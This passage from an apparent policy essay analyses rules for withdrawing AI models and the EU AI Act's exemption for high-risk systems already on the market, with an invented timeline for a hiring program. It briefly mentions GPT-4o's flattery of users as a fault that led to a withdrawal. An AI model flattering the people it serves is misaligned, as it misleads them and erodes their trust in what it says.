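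Khan objects that the OpenAI plan relies on measurements that don't yet exist, since experts have no agreed way to test for loss of control. The objection also applies to Anthropic's plan, where it matters more because an agency would take products off the market based on such tests. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation is immature and that governments could begin with lighter rules. Anthropic's experience in June is also a good argument for the court option. But court cases take time, and a model becomes harder to replace the longer people depend on it.

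The framework also leaves out many of the faults that have led to withdrawals so far. It would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or the abuse images made with Stable Diffusion, because neither is one of the four dangers. A developer could not carry out an order to restrict access to weights it had already published, and the size thresholds might exempt a smaller company with a capable open-weight model. A law like this would therefore work best for hosted models, which are already the easiest to withdraw, unless it also gave the agency power over hosting sites and cloud companies.

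### Old AI systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

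Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date. According to the explanatory text of the July amendments, if "at least one individual unit" was lawfully on the market in time, the company can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Because the exemption covers a design rather than individual units, it is more like the American exemption for old chemicals than the one for coal boilers.

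The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the system's design. The Act treats such a change as much the same as a "substantial modification", which it defines partly by comparison with the company's original assessment of the system. An exempt system may never have had that assessment, so companies and regulators will have to argue about which changes end the exemption.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The Act's prohibitions, such as the new one on sexual images, also apply to old systems.

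General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 are not exempt, but their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released three days after the cut-off. WSGR Data Advisor tells providers to check which of their models the AI Office can already act against, so the Commission probably can't yet request the withdrawal of an older model for breaching duties its provider has until 2027 to meet. It is also unclear who would have to bring WizardLM-2 into compliance, since Microsoft withdrew it and other people now supply it.

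The shortest grace period was for labelling. Companies have had to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since August 2026, but those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed six months and the Parliament three before they settled on four. A company that hosts its system can add the mark for all users at once, but copies of an old open-weight image generator will keep producing unmarked pictures.

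### A hiring system first sold in November 2027

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its first customer is a private employer. The dates and events in this example are invented.

| Date | What happens | Likely result under Article 111(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | The company sells the first copy | Exempt |
| January 2028 | It sells the same program to 200 more employers | Exempt, because the design is the same |
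| March 2028 | It repairs a security hole | Probably still exempt |
| September 2028 | It replaces the AI model that does the ranking | The new version probably has to comply in full |
| October 2028 | Some employers keep using the old version | The old version apparently stays exempt |
| 2 August 2030 | A city council still uses the old version, which the company had also marketed to public bodies | It has to comply |

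A competitor that sold its first copy on 3 December 2027 would have to meet all the requirements from the start, even if its program was better. The first company could keep selling its old design for years. Article 111(2) covers "operators", which include employers who use the program, so these employers would apparently also be exempt from their own duties, such as having a competent person oversee the rankings.

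The choice of model could affect how long the exemption lasts. If the program uses a hosted model and the host replaces it, as Z.ai did when it redirected GLM-5.2 requests to GLM-5.3, the ranking may change even though the hiring company has done nothing. A regulator might well call that a significant change. With a downloaded open-weight model, the company could keep the design exactly as it was, so the exemption gives companies a reason to keep old open-weight models.

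Suppose that in 2029 researchers find that the old version ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A national authority might not be able to recall it under the AI Act. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of old systems "only if" they change the design, which, read literally, rules out the recall power as well as the duties. But the explanatory text mentions only additional obligations, requirements and certification, so a regulator could argue that its power to deal with dangerous systems survives. Under other laws, the women could still sue for discrimination, and a data protection authority could order employers to stop using the program on applicants' personal data.

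### The argument over the loophole

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has called the delay and the exemption together "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU. The objection is that companies have another 16 months to put hiring and similar systems on the market, and that those systems may then escape the requirements indefinitely. A company could make a single sale in November 2027 to secure the exemption for all later customers.

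The legislators replied that the rules were not ready. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the postponement will "ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place". The Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed start dates and rejected a Commission plan to tie the start to the readiness of the standards.

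This is a reasonable defence of the delay, since a company can't prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. The loophole may also be smaller than it looks, because most software companies change their products often and will eventually lose the exemption. It will last longest for companies that leave an old design unchanged, as American power companies did with their boilers.

But the delay in standards doesn't explain why the exemption for private users has no end date. Once the standards exist, an old hiring system can be tested against them just as a new one can. In the same article, the legislators set final dates for public authorities, general-purpose models and labelling, and they could have set one for private employers too.
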